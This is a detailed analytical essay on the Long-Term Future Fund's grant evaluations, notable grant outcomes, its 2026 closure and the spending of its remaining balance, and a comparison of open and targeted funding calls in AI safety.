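Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give and recommends where, evaluated the LTFF in 2023. It wanted to know whether to rely on the fund's judgement, so it focused more on how the managers chose grants than on what the grants had achieved. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes its method. The researchers asked for information and picked out the questions most likely to decide their recommendation. They showed these questions to the fund for comment, then investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

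Giving What We Can's evaluators recommended the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) as a top-rated fund and planned to give it half the budget of their own new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. They found that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors in the field. But they thought the fund's managers should record more and better reasons for their grants and answer applicants faster. They attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty in finding enough evaluators as the number of applications grew.

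This was a weaker endorsement than "top-rated" suggests. The researchers had evaluated only one other fund in the field, what is now Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. They acknowledged that they lacked direct expertise, had conflicts of interest and had seen only limited information about the LTFF, partly because it was not set up for outside evaluation. At the time, Giving What We Can and EA Funds belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

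A companion report by Townsend (2023), *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, compares the two funds. Townsend could not say which would do more good with another dollar. He thought that the LTFF had more room to improve its procedures, and that Longview could spend longer on each grant because it made fewer and larger ones. But he thought a donation to the LTFF was more likely to pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded.

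The LTFF closed before Giving What We Can evaluated it again, though *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists a new evaluation of the fund among the organisation's next priorities. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for evaluation in the field, but only one was available and ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

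### The evaluations that EA Funds commissioned

In their August 2023 appeal, Linch and Parikh told donors that EA Funds was working with external investigators to evaluate past grants by the LTFF and its sister fund. They wanted to learn how the grants compared with Open Philanthropy's and which kinds had achieved the most. How thorough the evaluations were would depend partly on how much money EA Funds could raise for its running costs.

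In 2024, someone at EA Funds said it had commissioned some work to evaluate its grants but was unhappy with it, and that finding a better approach should be a priority for the second half of the year. EA Funds does not appear to have published the results of that work. It planned to assess areas such as technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and public communication separately. Two years later, the managers announced the fund's closure without an evaluation of its past grants.

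The 2023 appeal therefore had to rely on the managers' opinion of their own work. Their best guess was that their grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety and community-building, given what each funder knew at the time. The planned evaluations could have tested whether the results supported this view of the decisions.

### Three grants and what came of them

Robert Miles's videos are among the easiest results to count. When the LTFF gave him $39,000 in 2019, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. He made nine in the next two years, and by 2021 they averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one grant a year. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year on Patreon, so the fund could not claim all the credit. But Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, which would be the cost if the LTFF got a little less than a quarter of the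 credit.

Zhang and colleagues reported that by spring 2024 a typical video had between 100,000 and 200,000 views. More views do not necessarily make AI safer, and Sempere thought the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. An LTFF manager later said he knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles. This is better evidence than a view count, but he did not say how many there were or what they went on to do.

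The LTFF gave the SERI MATS training programme $316,000 in June 2022. A little over a year later, Linch and Parikh wrote that several of its graduates were working full-time on alignment at established research organisations, and that a smaller number were doing independent research or starting their own organisations. These outcomes, along with the growth in mentors and applicants, make the grant look like one of the fund's best. But the evidence comes from an appeal for donations, in which Linch and Parikh gave no numbers and did not say what the graduates would have done without the programme.

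The LTFF could also easily count the same success twice, because it funded the programme and also paid stipends to its graduates. If one of these graduates later joined a research organisation, the fund could credit the job to the programme grant or to the stipend, but a fair account has to divide the credit between them and give some to the mentors and later employers.

The third case is the independent research on sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by examining units one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of "features", using only a few at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature, and they find that many features correspond to one recognisable idea.

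The LTFF paid Logan Smith, who worked on this research, two years of stipends totaling $160,000. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper. Anthropic published similar research, which led towards "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its AI model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Linchuan Zhang counted the sparse autoencoder work, both independent and Anthropic's, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though he stressed that he was no expert. He also believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported.

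The senior researcher who objected to Zhang's draft pointed out that the two teams had published around the same time, but thought only Anthropic's results were convincing enough to justify other researchers building on them. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to judge it.

If the objection is right, the field would have learned nearly as much without the LTFF's money. The grants might still have been worthwhile if the second team's results made people more confident in the method, or if the work trained researchers who were later useful elsewhere. To decide between these views, an evaluator would need to ask people who adopted the method which paper persuaded them, and ask the researchers Anthropic hired whether they could have got those jobs without the grants.

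The grant also shows the risk of checking results only against the original purpose. One of Smith's stipends was officially for building language-model tools. A reviewer who looked only for those tools might have marked the grant as a failure and missed the research that Zhang admired.

### A video game that did not appear

In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about switching off an AI. Almost two years later, a critic who went through the grants database found no mention of the game outside EA Funds' records. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

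Oliver Habryka, who had led the evaluation, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something. He said he probably would not make it again, because of the lack of good results and because money had since become scarcer. But he still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety, and pointed out that most software start-ups produce nothing either. He estimated that $100,000 would pay for only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market salaries.

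Someone at EA Funds believed the developer had put in the promised hours. Grantees had to sign an agreement and report on progress every six months, and EA Funds could demand money back if they used it for another purpose. It was more reluctant to do so for poor progress, because it had not agreed with grantees in advance on what counted as satisfactory. EA Funds had sometimes paid other grants in stages, but not this one. Setting the criteria for staged payments could double the time needed to evaluate an application, and in mid-2022 the fund had plenty of money and too few evaluators.

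The critic claimed to have found many other grants that produced little or nothing, including some to video makers and independent researchers, but did not publish a list. The failed game and Miles's videos are too few cases to show how often the fund's grants succeeded.

Even a finished game might have been hard to assess. In the discussion that followed, an LTFF manager mentioned a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. He knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and thought it had almost no traceable long-term effect. Another participant knew several people who had learned about AI safety from the game and guessed that its effect was worth more than $100,000.

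### Why results are hard to judge

Some projects are easy to check. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing and published the paper and the test he had promised. He found that the models trained to score an AI's answers did not naturally learn to judge whether the answers followed instructions, and instead favoured answers that resembled ordinary internet text. This was a clear result for very little money, but its effect on the safety of later AI systems is much harder to know.

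To find out what a grant added, an evaluator has to compare the result with what would have happened without it. Linch and Parikh warned that each grant they highlighted had a fairly high chance of finding money elsewhere in some form. Suppose a project had a 60% chance of getting the same money from another funder three months later. On average, the LTFF's grant then added 40% of the project's value, plus whatever was gained in the other 60% of cases by starting three months sooner. The evaluator has to guess that probability, and asking the grantee years later may not improve the guess, because successful people may feel sure they would have managed without the grant.

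Several organisations can each claim full credit for the same result. A researcher may learn the basics on one charity's course, find a mentor through another's programme, live on an LTFF stipend for six months and then publish a paper at a university. If all four organisations count the paper, donors will think their money produced four papers instead of one.

Waiting longer makes results clearer but less useful for deciding what to fund next. The $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid was meant to turn their team's research on steering language models into academic publications. By spring 2024 two papers were online, but as far as Zhang knew, no conference or journal had published them, so it was too early to judge whether the grant had achieved its main purpose. Sempere's evaluation came at least two years after the grants it covered, and by then the LTFF had a new chair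 and was receiving different applications.

Townsend added that experts in reducing catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and that the field has no widely accepted measures of success. A project could succeed in building better tools for steering AI and still be a bad grant if those tools also speed up AI development. Evaluators can therefore agree on what the researchers produced and still disagree about whether the grant did good.

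Most of the information about results comes from people with a reason to look successful. Grantees send progress reports to the same fund that will decide on their next application, and fund managers describe results to the donors who pay for future grants. Successful projects are also more visible, because their founders keep publishing, hire people and apply for more money, while someone who gives up may leave no public record. An outsider would also miss the grants that the LTFF kept out of its public reports.

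### What to record when paying a grant

Some of these problems are much easier to deal with if the fund writes down what it expects in advance. Longview did this for some of its grants. For one of them, its staff had predicted how the grantee would perform on specific measures, and Townsend confirmed from public information that the grantee had met or exceeded those predictions. But forecasts were optional, and by 2023 Longview checked them only when considering whether to renew a grant.

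The table shows what a fund could have recorded for a grant like the video game, with invented entries.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected results, with dates and probabilities | Playable game within 12 months: 60%. At least 50,000 players within two years: 10% |
| What the applicant will do without the grant | Work on the game at weekends; has also applied to one other funder |
| Other support for the project | $20,000 of the developer's savings |
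| Each manager's score and main doubt | 4, may be too expensive to finish; 2, players may miss the point |
| Date of the check and who will do it | July 2024, by someone who did not evaluate the application |
| Permission to contact people and publish results | Yes, after the developer has seen the text |

The probabilities let a fund test its managers' judgement without measuring the final effect on the world. If the managers gave 50 projects a 60% chance of producing their main result, about 30 should produce it. If only 15 do, the managers are too optimistic. The managers should also record changes of plan, so that they don't mark down someone like Smith for finding a better project.

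The fund should keep similar records for applicants it narrowly rejects, because they are the best available guide to what grantees would have done without the money. In 2023, the LTFF was short of money and raised its bar, so it rejected some applicants who would have passed the old one. This gave it an unusual chance to get some idea of what its grants added, by comparing what those applicants had done two years later with the results of similar applicants funded before the change. The test would have been rough, because each group would have been small and managers may have changed their scoring when the bar moved, but it would have been far better than asking grantees to guess.

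LTFF grantees were already sending progress reports every six months, but someone independent also has to compare those reports with the original expectations and check a random selection. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds in 2021, suggested encouraging outside scrutiny by paying $2,000 for any review that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum rated highly enough, whatever it concluded. He saw that people might try to game the ratings. The scheme might also attract reviews of the most controversial grants and leave ordinary ones unreviewed.

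Checking all 820 grants would cost about $197,000, or 0.6% of the nearly $35 million the fund gave away, if a reviewer spent four hours on each at $60 an hour, the rate LTFF managers could charge. Checking 100 grants chosen at random would cost $24,000 and would be enough to estimate the share that met their stated aims to within about 10 percentage points, provided the reviewers could find out what had happened to all of them.

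## Closing a fund and spending what is left

Caleb Parikh announced the LTFF's closure on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 August 2026, and EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund there at the same time. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* presents the closure as the managers' own decision, made out of duty to the donors who had trusted them, while the notice on the fund's old home page attributes it to EA Funds. Neither the managers nor EA Funds could easily have closed the fund alone. The managers could resign, but the money belonged to the charity that housed EA Funds. EA Funds could have hired new managers under the old name, but it agreed with the outgoing team not to.

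### Why the managers left

Parikh stressed that the reasons were his own and that other managers might disagree with some. His first reason was the growing number of other funders, some of which were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The LTFF's managers regularly advised new funds.

This helps explain why the managers felt free to leave. It is a weaker argument for having no such fund, since EA Funds opened another one for small, early projects the same day. In late 2024, an LTFF manager had doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the fund did, because proposed alternatives often failed quickly or ended up doing less than planned.

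Parikh also thought he and his colleagues had better uses for their time. Some of these, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, were close to grantmaking but seemed likely to achieve more than evaluating grants directly.

His last reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the fund's host. Most LTFF grants suited CEA well, but some grants to individuals, companies or work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time. He believed the other managers felt similarly about this.

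Some of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere, so they were still interested in the work. This suggests that the friction with CEA mattered a good deal, though Parikh did not rank his reasons.

### Why unusual grants are harder for a charity

A charity may spend its money only on charitable purposes. If it gives to another registered charity, the recipient has the same duty and answers to a regulator. An individual or a company has no such duty, so the charity has to do more of the checking itself.

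| Recipient or project | What the charity has to work out |
|---|---|
| Registered charity | Whether the organisation is genuine and will use the money as agreed |
| Individual | Whether the work benefits the public, whether the pay is reasonable and how to document the spending |
| Company | Whether the money pays for a charitable project or mainly enriches the owners |
| Policy work | Whether the project involves lobbying or helps a political candidate |
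| Recipient abroad | Whether local law allows the payment |

These checks can take as long for a $5,000 stipend as for a much larger grant, which is a serious problem for a fund that makes hundreds of small grants.

The LTFF also had to follow more than one country's rules. When Effective Ventures housed EA Funds, a donation to the LTFF was legally a donation to either its British or its American charity, as Asya Bergal explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Neither kind of charity may support a candidate for office, but a British charity may campaign to change the law if the change would serve its purposes, while an American charity may do only limited lobbying on legislation.

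It can be hard to tell which rule applies. The LTFF's public list describes one grant as money to "lobby the CFTC", an American financial regulator. American tax law generally does not count trying to influence an agency's regulations as lobbying, but a lawyer would still need to know whether the grantee also planned to ask Congress for a new law.

A fiscal sponsor can take over much of this work. The sponsor is a registered charity that houses a project or receives money on its behalf. It checks that the work is charitable, accepts the grant, pays the bills and keeps the accounts, usually for a percentage of the money. The funder then makes only one ordinary grant to a charity. Ashgro did this for Alignment Ecosystem Development. EA Funds was itself a sponsored project of Effective Ventures, so in that case both the funder and the grantee relied on another organisation's charitable status.

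According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the platform's staff decide whether an individual's project qualifies as charitable and provide a sponsor if it does. If it doesn't, the applicant can receive money only from funders who can make non-charitable grants. The platform has a non-profit for charitable donations and a separate company that signs contracts with other recipients.

The company is useful to someone giving away private money, but it was less useful for the LTFF's balance, which people had donated to a charity. The managers could give some of that money to a company or an individual as long as the work served a charitable purpose, whichever platform handled the payment.

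Some legal obstacles are on the recipient's side. Habryka warned applicants to Lightcone Commons that he had found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India. A researcher in India replied that Indian law restricts foreign donations but exempts payments for services in the ordinary course of business. He or she suggested that the platform's company could buy research under a contract instead of making a grant. Habryka thought this was a fair point and said he would look into it.

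### Keeping or retiring the name

Parikh did not want a new team to inherit a reputation based on other people's judgement. He thought a new name would let Lowe Lundin build his own record at the Transformative AI Fund.

Giving What We Can declined to apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund, as he had hoped. If EA Funds had kept the name, some donors would probably have continued to rely on that evaluation without noticing that everyone it described had left.

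Retiring the name also disrupted donations. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had divided its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks between the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both were closing. Giving What We Can planned to pass on donations received before October 2026, because it expected each fund to make a final round of grants late in the year. Some later donations might go to Longview's nuclear weapons fund if it passed an evaluation due in December. Giving What We Can would hold the rest until further evaluations in early 2027.

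### Lowering the bar or passing money on

In 2023 the managers raised the funding bar because they were short of money. A fund that is closing has the opposite problem of too much money to spend in the time left. At the rate in the LTFF's last payout report, $5.36 million in eleven months, $3.7 million would have lasted seven to eight months. To finish sooner, the managers could fund weaker projects, make larger grants or give some of the money to another funder. Parikh chose to give money to another funder partly because the managers would not have to lower their bar much.

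A shared funding round gives fund managers more applications to choose from, but it also changes what their money achieves. The LTFF contributed about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, roughly 8% of the $24.3 million that funders had tentatively pledged. If every funder wanted to give the same project up to $100,000, the LTFF would pay about $8,200 under the platform's rule for sharing costs. The other funders would have covered that amount without the LTFF, so its money would in effect pay for projects further down their lists. The LTFF could make a clearer difference by supporting projects that few of the other funders wanted.

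### Pending applications and applicants' data

The managers promised to answer everyone whose application was still open. They would consider these applicants for part of the remaining money, and might also send promising applications, including some they had rejected, to Lundin's team. They would share an application only with the applicant's permission, and would tell the applicant when they did.

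They had already shared almost all the applications they had permission to share with Lightcone Commons. Those applicants did not have to apply again and could edit the imported version. Anyone who had refused permission had only 12 days after the announcement to submit their own application before the platform's first deadline on 23 August.

Applicants who agreed to share their applications with "other funders" may have given access to more people than they expected. At the LTFF, a handful of managers and their advisers read each proposal. On Lightcone Commons, all funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see it by default. Habryka speaks to prospective funders before they join, partly to make sure they will treat applicants' information as sensitive. Once they join, they can read the applications without committing any money.

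This mattered most to people who had told the LTFF about their health, a dispute with an employer or research that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who agreed to sharing before Lightcone Commons existed could not have had it in mind. The managers could have asked for permission again, but some applicants would have missed the deadline because they did not see the email in time. Letting people choose, when they first apply, which funders may see their application would avoid the problem.

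### Where the money was to go

The managers decided to keep control of about three-quarters of the balance and give the rest to the new fund.

| Use | Approximate amount | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing LTFF applications and longtermist projects | $2.8 million | LTFF managers |
| First grants of the Transformative AI Fund | $0.9 million | Lundin's team |

After the pledge of about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, roughly $0.8 million of the managers' share would remain for existing applicants through the LTFF's normal process.

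The announcement describes the split in two slightly different ways. In one passage, the managers oversee "up to three-quarters" of the money, with recommendations from Lundin, and the whole balance first moves to "[new fund]", evidently a placeholder that was never replaced. The next passage sets the share at three-quarters and gives the dollar amounts in the table. A later passage repeats the 75% and 25% shares, so these were probably the final decision. The managers do not appear to have corrected the text.

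Parikh wanted the new fund to start making grants immediately, without having to raise money first. This is a good reason to support it, but it is hard to reconcile with his reason for closing the LTFF. If donors had trusted particular managers, giving a quarter of their money to a different team departed further from their choice than any other part of the plan. Parikh advises the new fund, but this reduces the difference only a little because Lundin's team makes the decisions.

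### The conflict of interest

Most of the money the managers kept was going through a platform one of them had founded. Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators in the platform's first round, and Parikh also led two of the funders, the LTFF and the ARM Fund. Zvi, another evaluator, quotes Habryka as saying he has helped distribute more than $150 million through the LTFF, the ARM Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants.

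Lightcone Commons agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution. At the normal rates, the LTFF would have paid another $100,000 on a $2 million contribution, $60,000 to the platform and $40,000 to the evaluators whose advice it followed. If the managers had followed only Habryka's and Parikh's advice, those two would have earned the whole $40,000 for advising a fund they already helped to manage.

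A commenter on the announcement welcomed the waiver but argued that bias in choosing the grants mattered more than fees. Bias did put more money at stake, since it could affect the whole $2 million. But the LTFF's managers would have known many of the applicants under their normal process too, and people who donated because they trusted these managers had already accepted some of that risk.

The platform created another interest, because a larger first round with well-known participants could attract new funders, who would pay fees on their own grants. But the round could go ahead without the LTFF's money. Jaan Tallinn had made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others, and funders other than the LTFF had pledged about $12.3 million towards that condition.

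The managers said they had discussed what to do with the balance, but did not say whether Habryka took part in choosing his own platform. They could address much of the remaining concern by publishing a list of the grants the LTFF's share funded, naming the evaluator who recommended each one and any personal or professional tie to the recipient. This would be practical because every funder on the platform sees its own final list of grants.

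The other quarter of the balance also involved a conflict of interest. CEA was the LTFF's host and is the parent organisation of the Transformative AI Fund, so donations held by CEA helped start a new CEA programme. The money stayed within a similar field, and Parikh explained the choice publicly, but nobody independent of the LTFF and CEA appears to have reviewed either transfer.

### What has happened to the money since

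Some of the projects Lightcone Commons chose by mid-November 2026 may have had to wait for their money, because funders have two months to pay after confirming their final amounts. Habryka bars any funder who misses that deadline from future rounds. If the funders confirmed their amounts around 23 October, as planned, the LTFF's payments were due by about 23 December.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August, it already counted the seed grant as part of the fund's money. The LTFF's managers do not appear to have published their own account of what the other $2.8 million paid for.

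## What the grant records show about open and targeted calls

The LTFF considered applications for almost anything, while larger funders put far more money into subjects they had chosen themselves. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the results of open and targeted calls in AI safety, but the public grant records can be used to check some of the arguments for each.

### The case for open calls

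Supporters of open calls, such as EA Funds, argue that a funder can request only what its staff have already thought of. An open call may also reach people no funder has heard of, because applicants don't need an introduction.

*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by an LTFF manager, suggested that other funders often took 6 to 24 months to build up funding for a new subject, while the LTFF would read any proposal with a plausible case for improving the long-term future. An open fund can also step in when a large foundation leaves a subject for reasons unrelated to the subject's value. According to the manager, Open Philanthropy had recently announced that it would leave some areas for such reasons.

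Funders can also learn from applications what people in the field want to do. Reading the LTFF's applications gave Asya Bergal a better idea of what Open Philanthropy, where she also worked, might fund, and she persuaded her team there to look into certain areas sooner.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger warned against "thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He thought funding whatever passes a fixed standard made it easier to respect what grantees know about their own work.

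### The case for targeted calls

An open fund can only choose from the projects people propose. Applicants often pick a subject because their mentor works on it or because it will help them get a job, so a fund may receive dozens of proposals on a fashionable subject and none on an equally important one. With a targeted call, a funder can let researchers know that money is available for the neglected subject.

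Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. One favourite was testing systems meant to contain an AI that is trying to escape human oversight. Another area was the search for recognisable "features" inside neural networks, where the foundation wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders because most researchers were already using them.

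Proposals on one subject are also easier to compare. A specialist can rank 20 plans for detecting deception in language models, but an LTFF manager might have to compare such a plan with proposals for a podcast and a doctorate. The LTFF had to rely largely on references when it funded Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research. A funder that limits a call to learning theory in advance can recruit reviewers who understand it.

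A targeted call can also attract people who would never have applied to a general fund. An economist may not realise that a fund for the long-term future would pay for economics, or that AI safety has a problem economics could help with. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* sought researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about its 21 areas, and explained the risks it was worried about to show newcomers why the research mattered.

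Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also set a high bar for three of them, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new ways to align systems more capable than people. Someone with an idea the funder hadn't thought to request would probably have had to apply under one of these three areas.

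Targeted calls, like open ones, can reveal some of what the field wants. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, and invited people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. It could learn how many people wanted to work on the subjects it had listed, but much less about what they would have proposed without the list.

### Targeted calls in 2025 and 2026

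The table sets three targeted calls beside the last period for which the LTFF published a payout report.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety (2025) | Not published | Not published separately | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project (2025–26) | More than 800 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| UK AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | More than 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
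| LTFF, open call (May 2023 to March 2024) | 825 | 159 approved | Average of about $38,000 |

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months through its call. Berger credits the call with helping to raise the foundation's giving for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These figures cover everything the technical team funded, and the team also simplified its approval process for the call. So it is unclear how much of the increase came from each of naming subjects, faster approval and having more money to give.

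The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a deadline of 10 September, according to its *How to apply* page. The project's subject was broad for a targeted call. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals.

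The 60 awards went to projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will use the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Projects like these are good evidence that the call reached established academics outside the usual AI safety community. But the programme also offered computing resources, expert support and far more money than a typical LTFF grant, and any of these might have attracted the same people to an open call.

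The awards averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. Applications came from 42 countries, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the successful projects are in eight countries.

Each of the two British calls funded about 7% of its applicants, compared with 19% at the LTFF. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the smaller programme, which funded research on protecting infrastructure and social systems as they come to depend on AI. The gap in success rates is weak evidence of a general difference between open and targeted calls, since Astral Codex Ten's open grant round funded only 6% of its applicants in 2025.

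Targeted calls can also disappear quickly, as the LTFF manager complained in 2024. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, but it later announced on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep its AI governance call open indefinitely but closed it in January 2026. A researcher preparing a proposal for either call could have found it closed before the proposal was ready.

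### Four claims that grant records could test

The case for open calls implies four things about the LTFF's grants:

- Other funders did not know many of the recipients beforehand.
- The fund supported some subjects before anyone issued a targeted call for them.
- Larger funders later supported many of the same people.
- Rejected applicants achieved less than similar applicants who received grants.

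#### Other funders did not know the recipients

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy gave the best outside support for this claim in 2023, when EA Funds was separating from the foundation. EA Funds reported her as writing that its funds had supported projects Open Philanthropy often thought valuable "but didn't encounter ourselves". Bergal's estimate that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy supports the claim too. But neither gave a count of grantees, and a funder's staff may know a researcher who has never applied to them.

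Funders clearly already knew of some well-known recipients. Bergal and colleagues list four grants to Alexander Turner or his team before the $220,000 the fund approved in 2023. When the fund agreed to pay half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, MIRI was paying the other half. The SERI MATS training programme, one of the LTFF's most impressive grants, also had an earlier backer. Coefficient Giving says it made its first grant to the programme's forerunner, for $250,000, in 2019, when the programme was a side project run by students. The LTFF's grant followed in 2022.

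One commenter on the separation, who had experience with airborne disease, thought funders in effective altruism tended to look for expertise among people who shared their values. The commenter believed this led them to fund friends, or friends of friends, who were not always the leading specialists. An LTFF manager asked for examples, but the commenter would discuss specific grants only in private, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is plausible because many of the fund's applicants came from the effective altruism community.

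A researcher could test part of the claim by searching other funders' earlier grants for the name of every LTFF grantee, counting each person once. This would miss grantees whose names the LTFF withheld. It would also miss informal contact with other funders, which the LTFF could have recorded by asking applicants which funders they had already spoken to.

#### The fund reached subjects first

Three subjects give mixed results.

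| Subject | LTFF support | Targeted call |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory for AI alignment | Kosoy, late 2020 | Alignment Project, July 2025 |
| Steering a model by changing its internal signals | Turner's team, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, early 2025 |
| Interpretability, including sparse autoencoders | Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, from about 2022 | Open Philanthropy, October 2021 |

The LTFF funded Kosoy nearly five years before UK AISI opened the call through which it supported several learning-theory projects. Of the three cases, this one most clearly favours the LTFF, although MIRI was also supporting her work.

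In 2023 the LTFF gave $115,411 to Turner's team for work on steering language models. About two years later, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to find practical uses for methods that examine a model's internal workings, and it listed steering as one such use. Even so, someone had probably thought of asking for this research before the LTFF funded it. Habryka, who evaluated Turner's work, called steering an "obvious thing to try" and wanted many more people to try it, so a funder who shared his view could have issued a targeted call in 2023.

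In interpretability, a targeted call came before the LTFF's support for sparse autoencoders. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on aligning deep learning systems, which include language models. Interpretability was one of the call's four subjects. Nick Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, and Bergal, its chair at the time, wrote the call.

The result for interpretability depends on how narrowly one defines a subject. Open Philanthropy had requested work on interpretability before the LTFF funded Smith and Cunningham, but it had not asked for their method. If subjects are defined broadly enough, the LTFF could hardly have been first in any of them, because the Future of Life Institute invited proposals on making AI robust and beneficial in 2015, two years before the fund existed. For a fair test, one would need to define the subjects before looking at the dates.

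A fair test of the LTFF's foresight would also have to include every subject it funded, whether or not the subject later became popular. Choosing three successful subjects and looking for earlier grants makes the fund seem more far-sighted than it was. The fund may have supported dozens of other unrequested subjects that no later funder wanted, and the short descriptions in its database make those grants hard to classify. An early grant also doesn't show that the fund influenced later calls, since the people who wrote them may have learned about steering from published papers without noticing who funded the work.

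#### Larger funders followed

According to EA Funds, many organisations, projects and people received their first funding from the LTFF. EA Funds did not publish a list of them or say how many later received larger grants. UK AISI and several foundations publish their recipients, so someone could compare those names with the LTFF's database, but nobody appears to have done so.

Coefficient Giving backed the forerunner of SERI MATS, now called MATS, before the LTFF funded the programme, so the LTFF did not discover it for the larger funder. A search for LTFF grantees that Coefficient Giving later funded would still count MATS as an LTFF success unless it also checked the dates of earlier grants. Berger reports that MATS grew from five fellows to several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and that by MATS's own count more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security.

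Later support is also weak evidence when funders talk to one another. If the LTFF and Open Philanthropy both funded someone because of the same reference, the second grant did not independently confirm the first. But a search limited to grants would miss successful people who took jobs, such as the sparse autoencoder researchers Anthropic reportedly hired.

Large funders also had much more money to give. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. With that much new money, many former LTFF grantees would probably have received larger grants even if the LTFF had chosen people at random from the better half of its applicants. The number of grantees who later succeeded is therefore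 weak evidence that the fund chose well, unless it is compared with the same number for rejected applicants.

#### Rejected applicants did less well

The LTFF does not appear to have published any follow-up of the applicants it rejected, so there is no evidence for or against this claim. The managers have listed applications they narrowly rejected, but they disguised the applicants, so readers can't trace what happened to them.

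Even if grantees did much better than rejected applicants, it would be hard to tell whether the managers chose well, the money helped, or both. Comparing people just above and just below the funding bar reduces this problem, since they should have been similar when they applied. The 41 applicants that UK AISI shortlisted for the Alignment Project but did not fund are a small group suited to this comparison.

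*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, made such a comparison for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. It found that winning a grant led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that many unsuccessful applicants had found money elsewhere. Independent AI safety researchers in 2023 had fewer other sources of funding than established medical scientists, so an LTFF grant may have made more difference to them.

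This comparison would test the managers' judgement and the value of the money, but it could not show that an open call was better than a targeted one. Showing that would require tracking applicants from both kinds of call.

### How many grants would be enough

Hits-based giving depends on rare successes, which makes funders hard to compare. If 2% of one fund's grants become major successes and 4% of another's do, the second fund is twice as good at finding them, but the expected difference is only two successes per 100 grants.

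| Grants followed | Major successes at 2% | Major successes at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (Alignment Project, first round) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 141 (LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024) | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 820 (LTFF, 2017 to 2026) | 16.4 | 32.8 |

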